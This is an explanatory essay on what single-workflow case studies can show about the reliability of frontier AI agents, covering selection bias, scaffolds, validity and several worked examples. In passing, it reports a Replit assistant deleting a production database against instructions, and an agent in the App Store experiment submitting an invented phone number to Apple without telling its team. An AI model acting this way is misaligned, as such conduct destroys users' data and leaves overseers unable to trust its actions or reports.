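# What single-workflow case studies can and cannot establish about frontier model reliability

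## What a single-workflow case study is and what reliability means

A single-workflow case study closely examines an AI system doing one real line of work for one user, team or experimenter, such as maintaining one company's code, running one small shop, or getting one app through a store's review. The person running the study reads what the system did and judges the result in detail, whereas a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) reduces many attempts to a score. These studies have become more common since 2025 because frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, now take on projects that last for days and are hard to grade well automatically. People cite the studies as evidence that a model is or isn't reliable.

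Single-workflow case studies contain very different amounts of evidence. A complaint can be a single paragraph on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, reporting that a program failed on the first thing the user tried. A documented experiment has a stated task, a named model and a write-up of costs and failures. The fullest kind is an instrumented record, in which a team logs every session of its AI agent (a model that acts through software tools in a loop), perhaps thousands over months, and can count failures as well as describe them. The logs hold many runs (a run is one attempt at one task from start to finish), but however many there are, they all come from one workflow, with its own tasks, tools, data and people.

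Social scientists have long studied single cases to understand a larger class of similar ones. AI case studies have the same purpose, though it often goes unstated. A developer who writes up a bad month with a coding agent usually wants readers to conclude something about the model, and they usually do.

### Where case studies sit among AI evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of testing AI into five levels, from cheap and automatic to slow and labour-intensive. The examples and drawbacks in the table come from the essay version, which has the same title.

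| Level | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | MMLU and GPQA, sets of multiple-choice questions | Users rarely put multiple-choice questions to a model |
| Open-ended chat tests | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | Exchanges last one turn or a few |
| Agent benchmarks scored by outcome | SWE-bench (fixing real software issues), WebArena (tasks on websites) | The score shows whether the agent finished, not how |
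| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | The Time Horizon tests of the evaluator METR | Tasks are predefined and closed off from live systems |
| Open-world evaluations | An AI agent running a shop or building a compiler | Results are hard to reproduce or compare |

Kapoor and colleagues give five loose criteria for an open-world evaluation. It takes place in a live setting, with real users, services or platforms. It uses one task or a handful. Each task would take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA. Evaluators judge the results mainly through qualitative analysis of logs showing what the agent read, reasoned and did, rather than by an average score.

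No single criterion decides whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Having an agent build a compiler inside a sealed container counts, even though the environment is closed, because it is a single long task and people assess the result by reading it. The same tasks can also be classified differently depending on how they are graded. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for grading by human experts, which brings it close to an open-world evaluation. But most published results come from a variant graded by a language model, and that variant works much like an ordinary outcome-only benchmark.

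Many open-world evaluations are single-workflow case studies, but plenty of case studies don't qualify. Kapoor and colleagues count a real deployment as an open-world evaluation only if someone has systematically and publicly documented what the agent did. User complaints and companies' private logs of their own agents rarely meet that standard.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes under favourable conditions. One success is enough to establish it. For example, an agent publishing an app shows that agents can publish apps. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the system performs. One success is weak evidence of reliability because the system might succeed only once in twenty attempts.

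The four adverbs come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability and found that the same four dimensions recur.

- Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when someone runs it again under identical conditions. A customer-service agent that grants a refund on one run and refuses the identical request on the next lacks it.
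- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions shift. An agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but stumbles over "end my plan" is brittle, although the customer wants the same thing.
- Predictability is whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail. If an assistant puts 80 percent confidence on its answers, about four in five should be right. If it is just as confident about its wrong answers, the user can't tell which ones to check.
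- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how bad the failures are. One agent tidying a folder leaves the files in the wrong order; another deletes them.

All four are separate from capability, so a modest system can be more reliable within its limits than a highly capable one. Rabanser and colleagues measured 15 models and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

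A case study provides better evidence about some of these dimensions than others. Measuring consistency requires repeated runs of the same task, which a one-off project doesn't supply. Measuring robustness requires varied conditions, and measuring predictability requires a record of stated confidence to compare with results. For safety, however, one incident can prove that a severe failure is possible, though not how often it happens. For example, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

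*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a reliability claim as valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions under which the claim should hold) and documented evidence. Most informal case studies offer some evidence but leave out the definition and the envelope. For example, "It kept getting things wrong" could mean that the code crashed or that it ran but ignored the team's conventions, and a reader can't compare the complaint with anything until the writer says which.

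### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists use three terms for the ways a study can mislead even when every fact in it is true.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. Kapoor and colleagues mention models that always guess on multiple-choice medical questions. Guessing raises the score but would harm clinical decisions, so the score is a poor measure of clinical usefulness.

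A study has internal validity if it identifies what caused its outcome. Suppose a team's coding agent starts making more mistakes in the same week that its model is updated and the team moves to an older, messier part of its code. The team can't yet blame the update, because the change of code could also explain the mistakes.

External validity is whether a finding holds for other tasks, users, settings and times. An agent that does well on one firm's web application may do badly on the software in a medical device.

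Case studies have an advantage in construct validity because real work is closer to what people care about than a test question is. They lose this advantage when the work demonstrates one property and readers think they are learning about another. Two software projects from early 2026 show how easily this happens.

### The compiler and the browser

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini (February 2026), describes an experiment in which sixteen agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code (here, C) into instructions a processor can execute. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passed 99 percent of the tests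 in most standard compiler test suites.

A few weeks earlier, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* had described a similar effort at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

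Within hours of the compiler's release, a user opened the first issue on its GitHub page, titled "Hello world does not compile". On fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, the compiler failed on the sample program from its own instructions because it looked for some standard files in the wrong place. The issue drew 288 thumbs-up reactions and more than 200 comments, according to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent comparison of Claude's compiler with GCC, a long-established free compiler.

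In that comparison, Claude's compiler translated all 2,844 C files of the Linux kernel without an error, but the final step of joining them into one program failed. Carlini had warned that the compiler's own tools for the last stages were still buggy and that his demonstration video relied on GCC's, which may explain the different result. Claude's compiler also compiled the database SQLite into a program that gave correct answers, but the program took over two hours to finish a set of operations that GCC's version, with optimisation switched off, finished in about ten seconds. The size of the slowdown depends on the workload. The reported ratio is 737 to 1, but nearly all of it comes from one of the 42 operations, which alone took 7,432 seconds. Without that operation, the slowdown is on the order of ten times, and inserting 100,000 rows took less than twice as long.

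The browser had more problems at first. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), a critic objected that Cursor had supplied no working version of the code, build instructions or demonstration that others could reproduce. Cursor soon fixed the build problems, and the programmer Simon Willison described getting the browser running on his own machine in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Other users complained on GitHub that the browser's welcome page hung when they used the standard build script.

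Kapoor and colleagues argue that people disagreed about whether these projects succeeded because the claim being tested was left unstated. Both projects were strong evidence that agents can work productively for days or weeks on a well-specified task, but weak evidence that agents can produce software people could use. Enthusiasts and critics both described the compiler accurately, but enthusiasts compared it with what earlier agents had managed, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would deliver.

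The diagnosis fits the browser better than the compiler. Carlini's post describes the compiler project as a capability benchmark, meant to find what models can "just barely achieve today". It lists the compiler's defects and warns that it is not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one. Many readers judged it as a product anyway. Cursor's post said the goal was to test how far autonomous coding could go, but it listed no shortcomings of the browser itself. When critics objected, Lin replied that a browser for end users was not the goal for now. He went further in an interview published in Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, saying that the team "never intended for it to be a production software or usable". The object of study was the software coordinating the agents. One agent had switched off JavaScript, which most modern websites need, while others were still building support for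 it.

The phrase "from scratch" was undefined. The agents used an existing library for part of the page layout, and Lin told Willison that he had never specified which components they should write themselves. People could disagree about whether using the library was a broken promise or a reasonable engineering decision, and further testing of the browser would not settle the disagreement.

### From one run to a general claim

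Concluding from Carlini's compiler that frontier models can reliably build large software systems takes five inferences, each of which can be wrong even if the others are right. A writer can avoid all five by claiming only that this model, in this setup, did this once.

The compiler project was not chosen at random. C has a published standard, ready-made test suites and a trusted compiler to check against. Lin likewise chose a browser partly because browsers are well specified and progress on them is easy to see. Both projects are sensible choices for finding a model's limits, but they are a poor basis for estimating how it does on typical work. Failed projects are also less likely to become blog posts.

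We can't tell from the finished compiler how much credit belongs to the model alone. Carlini wrote that most of his effort went into the tests, the environment and the feedback around the agents. When all sixteen got stuck on the same bugs in the Linux kernel, he built a new testing system that used GCC to separate the problems. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) took this as proof that the project still needed a human engineer.

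"Reliably" also implies a failure rate, which can't be calculated without the total number of attempts. One finished compiler is a single success and doesn't show how many comparable projects would have failed. Not knowing the total also weakens the case against a model when the only evidence is one serious failure.

Even if we knew how reliably an agent builds compilers, we would not know how reliably it handles other workflows. Few jobs come with thousands of ready-made tests and an existing product that is nearly always right to check against, and an agent that depends on such feedback may do much worse without it.

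Finally, a case study can go out of date when a new model is released. Carlini had given the same project to earlier versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Its successor, Opus 4.6, produced one that compiled the Linux kernel. A careful study of the Opus 4.5 attempt would have been correct about that model but a poor guide to what Opus 4.6 could do.

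## How cases are chosen and which ones are reported

A case study reaches readers only if someone tries the task, sees the attempt through, writes it up and finds an audience. Attempts drop out at every step, and those that remain aren't typical of those that began. The resulting distortion, which methodologists call a selection effect, can mislead readers even when every published account is accurate.

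### From attempt to audience

People are more likely to give an agent a job they expect it to do well, so its success rate on those jobs is probably higher than it would be across all the work they could have given it. Researchers looking for a model's limits instead pick tasks it may well fail. Stories of serious damage come disproportionately from demanding use, because the heaviest users have the most sessions in which something rare can go wrong, and an agent's mistakes can do the most damage when it is connected to live systems.

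Many failed attempts go unreported. A user whose agent makes no progress in twenty minutes closes the window and does the job by hand, leaving no product to show and no incident to report. This makes success look more common than it was. Severe failures still get reported, because people remember a deleted database whether or not the project is finished.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report attempts that would normally go unreported. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. Before the main runs, the team tried each paper once with the model's reasoning switched off and judged the output too poor to send to the graders. The grades therefore cover only the better runs, which readers know because the team reported the trials.

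Writing up an attempt takes effort, so people do it when they have something notable to report. Developers write blog posts when an agent builds a working compiler or deletes a database, but hardly anyone writes about an agent that fixed a bug adequately after one correction. Published accounts therefore contain a larger share of extreme successes and failures than the use they are drawn from.

Readers then pass on what surprises them. The bug that stopped Claude's celebrated compiler from handling "Hello world" was ordinary, but hundreds of people reacted to it. Successes spread in a similar way. The first success at a task gets the most attention and often comes while the success rate is still low.

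### What large numbers do to rare events

Suppose 100 people independently give an agent the same task, and each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent, and on average three people succeed. If only the people who succeed write about it, every report will describe a success, even though the agent fails about 97 percent of the time.

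Suppose 100 people try a workflow with a model, and a reader hears only about one who succeeded. That success is very weak evidence about the success rate, because at least one success among the 100 would be practically certain at a rate of 30 percent and still 95 percent likely at a rate of 3 percent. If the reader had instead picked one of the 100 people in advance, that person's success would be ten times as likely at the 30 percent rate as at the 3 percent rate. The same success is therefore much stronger evidence when someone chose the case before knowing how it would turn out.

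Accurate reports of failures can make a model seem less reliable than it is. If a fault occurs in one session in 10,000, a million sessions produce about 100 cases of it. All 100 reports can be true even though 99.99 percent of sessions don't have the fault. A developer who runs five sessions every working day would expect to see it about once in eight years. That may still be too often if the fault destroys data, and a company with a thousand such developers would expect to see it about once every two working days.

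The number of complaints also grows with use. If a vendor cuts the fault rate from one in 10,000 sessions to one in 100,000 while use grows from one million sessions to ten million, the model still produces about 100 complaints. Someone who judged the model by the volume of complaints would miss the improvement.

### Selection on the dependent variable

Missing attempts distort explanations as well as rates. If ten celebrated agent projects all had extensive test suites, we still couldn't conclude that the tests made them succeed, because most abandoned projects may have had them too. Likewise, vague instructions may not explain why some people lost files to an agent, even if all of them gave such instructions, since most people whose files are safe may have done the same.

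Social scientists call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome the researcher wants to explain. The political scientist Barbara Geddes illustrated it in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), using research on economic growth. Scholars had concentrated on a few fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions during their countries' fastest growth, and many analysts concluded that repressing labour contributed to growth. They assumed that slower-growing countries repressed labour less.

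Geddes tested whether labour repression went with faster growth in a wider sample of developing countries. She scored each country from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for banned or state-controlled unions or severe violence against workers, and compared the scores with growth in output per head between 1960 and 1982. The apparent relationship disappeared. The slope was slightly negative, and repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, because a comparison of two variables leaves out everything else that affects growth, but the five successes could never have supported it.

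Researchers can end up with cases that share an outcome even when they choose them by something else, such as region. When Geddes looked only at East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. But those countries were also fast growers, averaging 5.2 percent, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa. Someone who studies coding agents only through a vendor's customer stories has the same problem, because those stories come from satisfied customers. So does someone who relies on a product's bug tracker, where people report problems. A researcher needs both successes and failures to learn what separates them.

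### What selected cases can still show

A single success still establishes a capability, even if it came after many failures. Kapoor and colleagues defend open-world evaluations partly for this reason. They want to know the best an agent can do with ample resources and some help, because capabilities that now require favourable conditions may soon be widespread.

Their own experiment, in which an agent published an iPhone app, shows why this can be useful without a success rate. Developing and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of the roughly $1,000 cost, and most of the rest paid for monitoring the app's status. At $25 an attempt, a spammer could afford many failures. The team told Apple about the result a month before publishing it and warned that app stores might soon see thousands of automated submissions.

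Researchers can also learn how an outcome came about by reading a run's logs closely. In one run, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. They saw this directly in the logs, without having to infer it by comparing cases. Finding out whether successful agents avoid doing this would require studying some successful runs.

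Collier and Mahoney (1996) argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias should worry qualitative researchers even if they don't care whether their findings generalise. A researcher who wants only to explain one failed run still has to decide which of its many features mattered, which is hard without a successful run for comparison.

### Interests and discretion

The people who report cases often have a stake in them. Vendors, for example, choose which demonstrations to publish. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten long-standing problems. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirmed that the company "did try other major problems without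 success" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, 2026).

Critics can be just as selective. Someone who quotes only the 737-to-1 slowdown from the independent test of Claude's compiler is citing an accurate number, but it is the compiler's worst result in that test.

Developers can hide failures especially easily when the output is an AI-written research paper. Papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that an acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how reliably a system produces good research. The randomness of peer review weakens that evidence further. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. If each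 submission had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted twenty would have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Some developers do report the total. The team behind AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes papers by itself, reported entering three in a workshop's blind review, of which one scored above the acceptance threshold.

Independent researchers have discretion too. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents could handle all the engineering but could not make substantial progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both papers. This result fits the views of some of the core team, who are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to start improving itself soon in a way that leads to runaway superintelligence. The team discloses this and acknowledges that their views could have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs.

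The core team also reports where its coauthors disagree with it. The core team attributes the failures to a lack of creativity and judgment, while some coauthors attribute them to poor reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", meaning the agents got stuck on early conclusions. Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30 percent. Nearly all of those who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen.

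Readers can learn from a disclosure which way to discount a finding, but not by how much. The team's efforts to give the agents a better chance are more reassuring. It extended their deadline by 24 hours and repeated one experiment with a different model and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), and the new setup failed in similar ways. It still matters that the team picked only two papers, both aimed at a top conference, and that the graders knew an AI had written what they were grading. The researchers say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's summary of the study, that they would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators". Studying cases in the order they arrive, or registering a plan in advance, would further limit researchers' discretion.

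### Counting every attempt on the Erdős problems

Mathematics has some of the best records of AI failures alongside successes. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many questions that he could not answer, and in 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, launched a website to catalogue them. Because the list is public, researchers can run an AI system on all of it and report how many problems it solved.

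Early publicity covered only solutions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), OpenAI researchers promoted GPT-5's progress on the problems as a breakthrough in October 2025, and the company faced a backlash. GPT-5 had found ten solutions that were already in the literature. This was useful, since "open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician had searched online and found no solution. According to Scientific American, AI tools later helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature.

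*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many problems were attempted as well as how many were solved. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker flagged 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, eight had solutions in the literature and five seemed new, though three of those five solved only part of a problem.

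A headline about five newly solved Erdős problems would have been accurate, but it would have left out that the agent produced something new on fewer than one in 100 of the problems it tried, and that more than two-thirds of the gradable answers its own checker had passed were wrong. The error rate matters more to anyone who has to rely on the answers, because a person must find the errors. Feng and colleagues add that stories about AI speeding up science usually leave out the time this checking takes. Their hardest task was establishing whether a solution was already known, and their count of new solutions was once nine. The team's later paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), reports four.

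The fraction is still only a rough success rate. The mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that failed the automatic check, so they may have missed correct ones. The problems also vary greatly in difficulty. Feng and colleagues judged that the ones Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them.

AI systems have since solved famous problems, but record-keeping has not always improved. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that developers often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, called such announcements "a numerator without a denominator" and set out to report the number of attempts as well as the successes. Bloom picked what he considered the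 most interesting and difficult problems still open, which became 68 conjectures. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom kept separate records of further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and these attempts brought the number of conjectures GPT-6 Astra had resolved to five. One result was a disproof of a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. According to the records, Astra managed this in two of four attempts, and 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. Announcing the disproof alone would have been spectacular, but it would have left out those failures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly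 $20,000 for the original test. Adamczewski and Bloom also report that Astra resolved two of the conjectures every time it tried, six times out of six and four out of four, so an average success rate over all 68 conjectures would not describe those two or the 63 that it never solved.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an internal model, with 722 papers grouped into 372 results. This time OpenAI also said how many problems it had posed, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27 percent solve special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems posed. By 10 October,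 three proofs had been withdrawn. Leech and colleagues call the overall rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is well below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

Outsiders can also set the problems, so that a vendor can't choose favourable ones. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research questions whose answers their contributors know but have never posted online. After the first round, OpenAI judged at least five of its model's ten attempts likely to be correct (*First Proof submissions*, 2026). In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had experts referee the proofs.

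| Effort | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, Aletheia | 700 | 5 apparently new, some partial | 0.7% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| The same model, including extra attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | About 4,000 | 372, about 234 of them in full | 9%, or 6% in full |
| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7 | 70% |

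These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the problems were so different. Adamczewski and Bloom chose from the problems still open in August 2026, after AI had already solved some of the best-known Erdős problems, so their 3 percent understates how well AI had done on Erdős problems overall. First Proof's problems all had short proofs that people had already found. Its 70 percent also counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems earned a passing grade, so a user with only one of those systems might have solved fewer.

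## Separating the model from its tools, its human helpers and its setting

Knowing how someone chose a case doesn't tell us what caused its outcome. Readers usually credit or blame the model, but at least eight things jointly produce the result of a run:

- The model itself.
- The scaffold, which determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and how often it can retry.
- Settings, such as how much reasoning the model does before it acts. In trials with reasoning switched off, Kirgis and colleagues saw agents skim the research literature instead of reviewing it in depth.
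- The prompt, including anything it tells the agent about how people will judge its work.
- The user's skill. When Carlini's agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, he built them a new testing system, which a less experienced user might not have thought of.
- Human help during the run. In an experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.
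- The environment, such as the websites, files and installed programs the agent has to work with.
- The grader, which may be a person, a test suite or a company's review team.

These factors can also interact. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, two scaffolds gave agents a different copy of a program than the grader used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt part of the software with its own copy, and the grader then crashed. Someone who saw only the scores would have blamed the model. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported in 2026 that it had got worse. Any of the eight factors could have been the reason, and people disagreed about which one it was.

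### How much depends on the scaffold

Researchers have measured the scaffold's effect by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it, and some of the differences are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in one scaffold and 34 percent in another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4o solved ten of 15 customer-service tasks with one scaffold and six with another.

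*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by contrast, tested three models, each on 642 tasks in three scaffolds, and found that the scaffold made little difference overall. It explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, compared with 2.7 percent for the model and 32 percent for the task. Even so, one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the others, and another used twice as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per solved task in one scaffold as in another. The scaffold may have mattered less here because all three scaffolds are made for coding, whereas the fall from 68 to 34 percent came from replacing a coding scaffold with a general one.

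*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Across all the runs, the model accounted for 53 percent of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38 percent and the particular pairing of the two for 9 percent. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data can't separate those models' contributions from their scaffolds'. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the model's share rose to 81 percent and the scaffold's fell to 14 percent, though with so few runs the scaffold's true share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The runs also span three years of rapid progress in models, so the scaffold would probably account for more of the difference among models released in the same month.

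Some pairings of model and scaffold work unusually well or badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 percent, with one company's scaffold. GPT-4o scored 26 percent with the same scaffold, one of its worst results, but 38 or 39 percent with two others. A developer who tried only the first scaffold would underestimate GPT-4o.

Most single-workflow case studies use one model in one scaffold, so they have the same problem as Bulut's 93 models, and more data from the same setup doesn't solve it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well rankings from 22 agent benchmarks would hold up if someone repeated the evaluation under similar conditions. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84, and even infinitely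 many extra tasks would have raised those scores by at most about 0.1, because the benchmarks included too few scaffolds.

A team with thousands of logged sessions may therefore know a great deal about its system and little about the model inside it. This doesn't matter to someone who plans to use the same system, but it does if they conclude that the model would do as well, or as badly, in a different one.

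### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues documented their App Store experiment in enough detail to show where much of the result came from. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can control a browser and work on long tasks. They wanted to know whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, so the app itself could be simple. The team spent about eight hours and $50 setting up a virtual Mac, logging, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They then did two dry runs that stopped short of submission, and fixed the problems these exposed before the real attempt.

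In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four of them because of Apple's requirements or the setup. For example, Apple prevents software from approving its two-factor login requests, and someone had to restart OpenClaw after it crashed. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the team had already given the agent the credentials it couldn't find. After a team member suggested reusing them, the agent found a stored key that let it keep checking the app's status.

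Kapoor and colleagues classed the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure problem, which they acknowledge was a judgment call. That classification makes sense for finding out what the model can do, but for someone who depends on the whole system, a crash that requires a manual restart is a failure whichever part caused it.

People and software also contributed to the cost, nearly all of which came from waiting for Apple. The team had set the agent to check for news every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of 30, which made the wait much more expensive. Partway through, the agent began, unprompted, handing the checks to subagents (helpers that work separately from the main agent) and keeping shorter notes. This cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

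The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number, from a range reserved for fictional use, instead of asking the team for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the number only when reviewing the logs. The agent had asked for help with the credentials, so a user watching it might reasonably have expected it to ask again. The prompt may be partly responsible, because the team had told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would judge it on how often it needed avoidable help.

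Apple's approval was also a loose test of quality, since the published app has a sound switch that does nothing and an App Store screenshot with formatting errors.

The experiment shows that an agent with this preparation and this much help can get a simple app through Apple's review. The team ran the full process only once, so we can't tell how often the agent would succeed. Apple's reviewers also raised no objections, so the agent never had to deal with a rejection, which could well be the hardest part.

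### Two research papers and a rerun

Kirgis and colleagues call their experiments shadow evaluations, because each agent shadows the authors' own study without seeing its findings. One study, Personas, asked whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other, TabPFN, asked how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

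Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, including the 24-hour extension, $3,000 of model credit, separate credit for experiments, and access to AI tools that review papers. The papers' authors wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches. Besides extending the deadline, the team fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked the agents to rewrite their papers to be more readable.

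The authors gave the Personas attempt 2 out of 6 (a reject) and the TabPFN attempt 1 out of 6 (a strong reject). Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN attempt, objected that the agent had tested a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to identify five ways the agents failed. For the rerun, they gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a scaffold made by the model's developer, OpenAI.

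| Failure | Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, two runs | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | Relied mostly on small, hand-picked or synthetic data | Ran experiments that were too small, but found a suitable real dataset |
| Uncreative response to problems | Answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing claims | Made no novel contribution |
| Failure to backtrack | Dropped the most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never started over | Spent most of its time on different hypotheses and scaled one up late |
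| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half the model credit unspent | Spent all the credit in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left |
| Drift from instructions | Exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used its paid review | Produced misformatted figures and no appendices |

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the rerun reproduced nearly all of the failures, but how far this is true depends on how broadly the failures are described. "Poor awareness of resources" covers both runs, although Opus 4.8 spent too little and GPT-5.6 Sol spent too fast. The scaffold may explain some of this difference. In the Codex setup, a loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left, so the agent could hardly have finished with most of its credit unspent.

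The grades may also be biased. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approaches. But at least one defect didn't depend on their opinion. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the conference allowed nine, so the organisers would have rejected them without a review.

The team also had reasons to worry about the scaffold. The bug in OpenClaw crashed the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Each time, the team restarted the session with a short summary and a pointer to the project files, and the agent lost some of what it had been tracking. In an early pilot, another model, GPT-5.3 Codex, couldn't use OpenClaw effectively.

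The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The results therefore don't show what the best system available at the time could have done.

### Process tracing

Three runs are too few for a statistical comparison, but they contain a lot of evidence about what happened during each run. Political scientists have the same kind of evidence when they try to explain one war or one election, and they use process tracing to infer causes from evidence inside a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

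| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | Still possible | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with all rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

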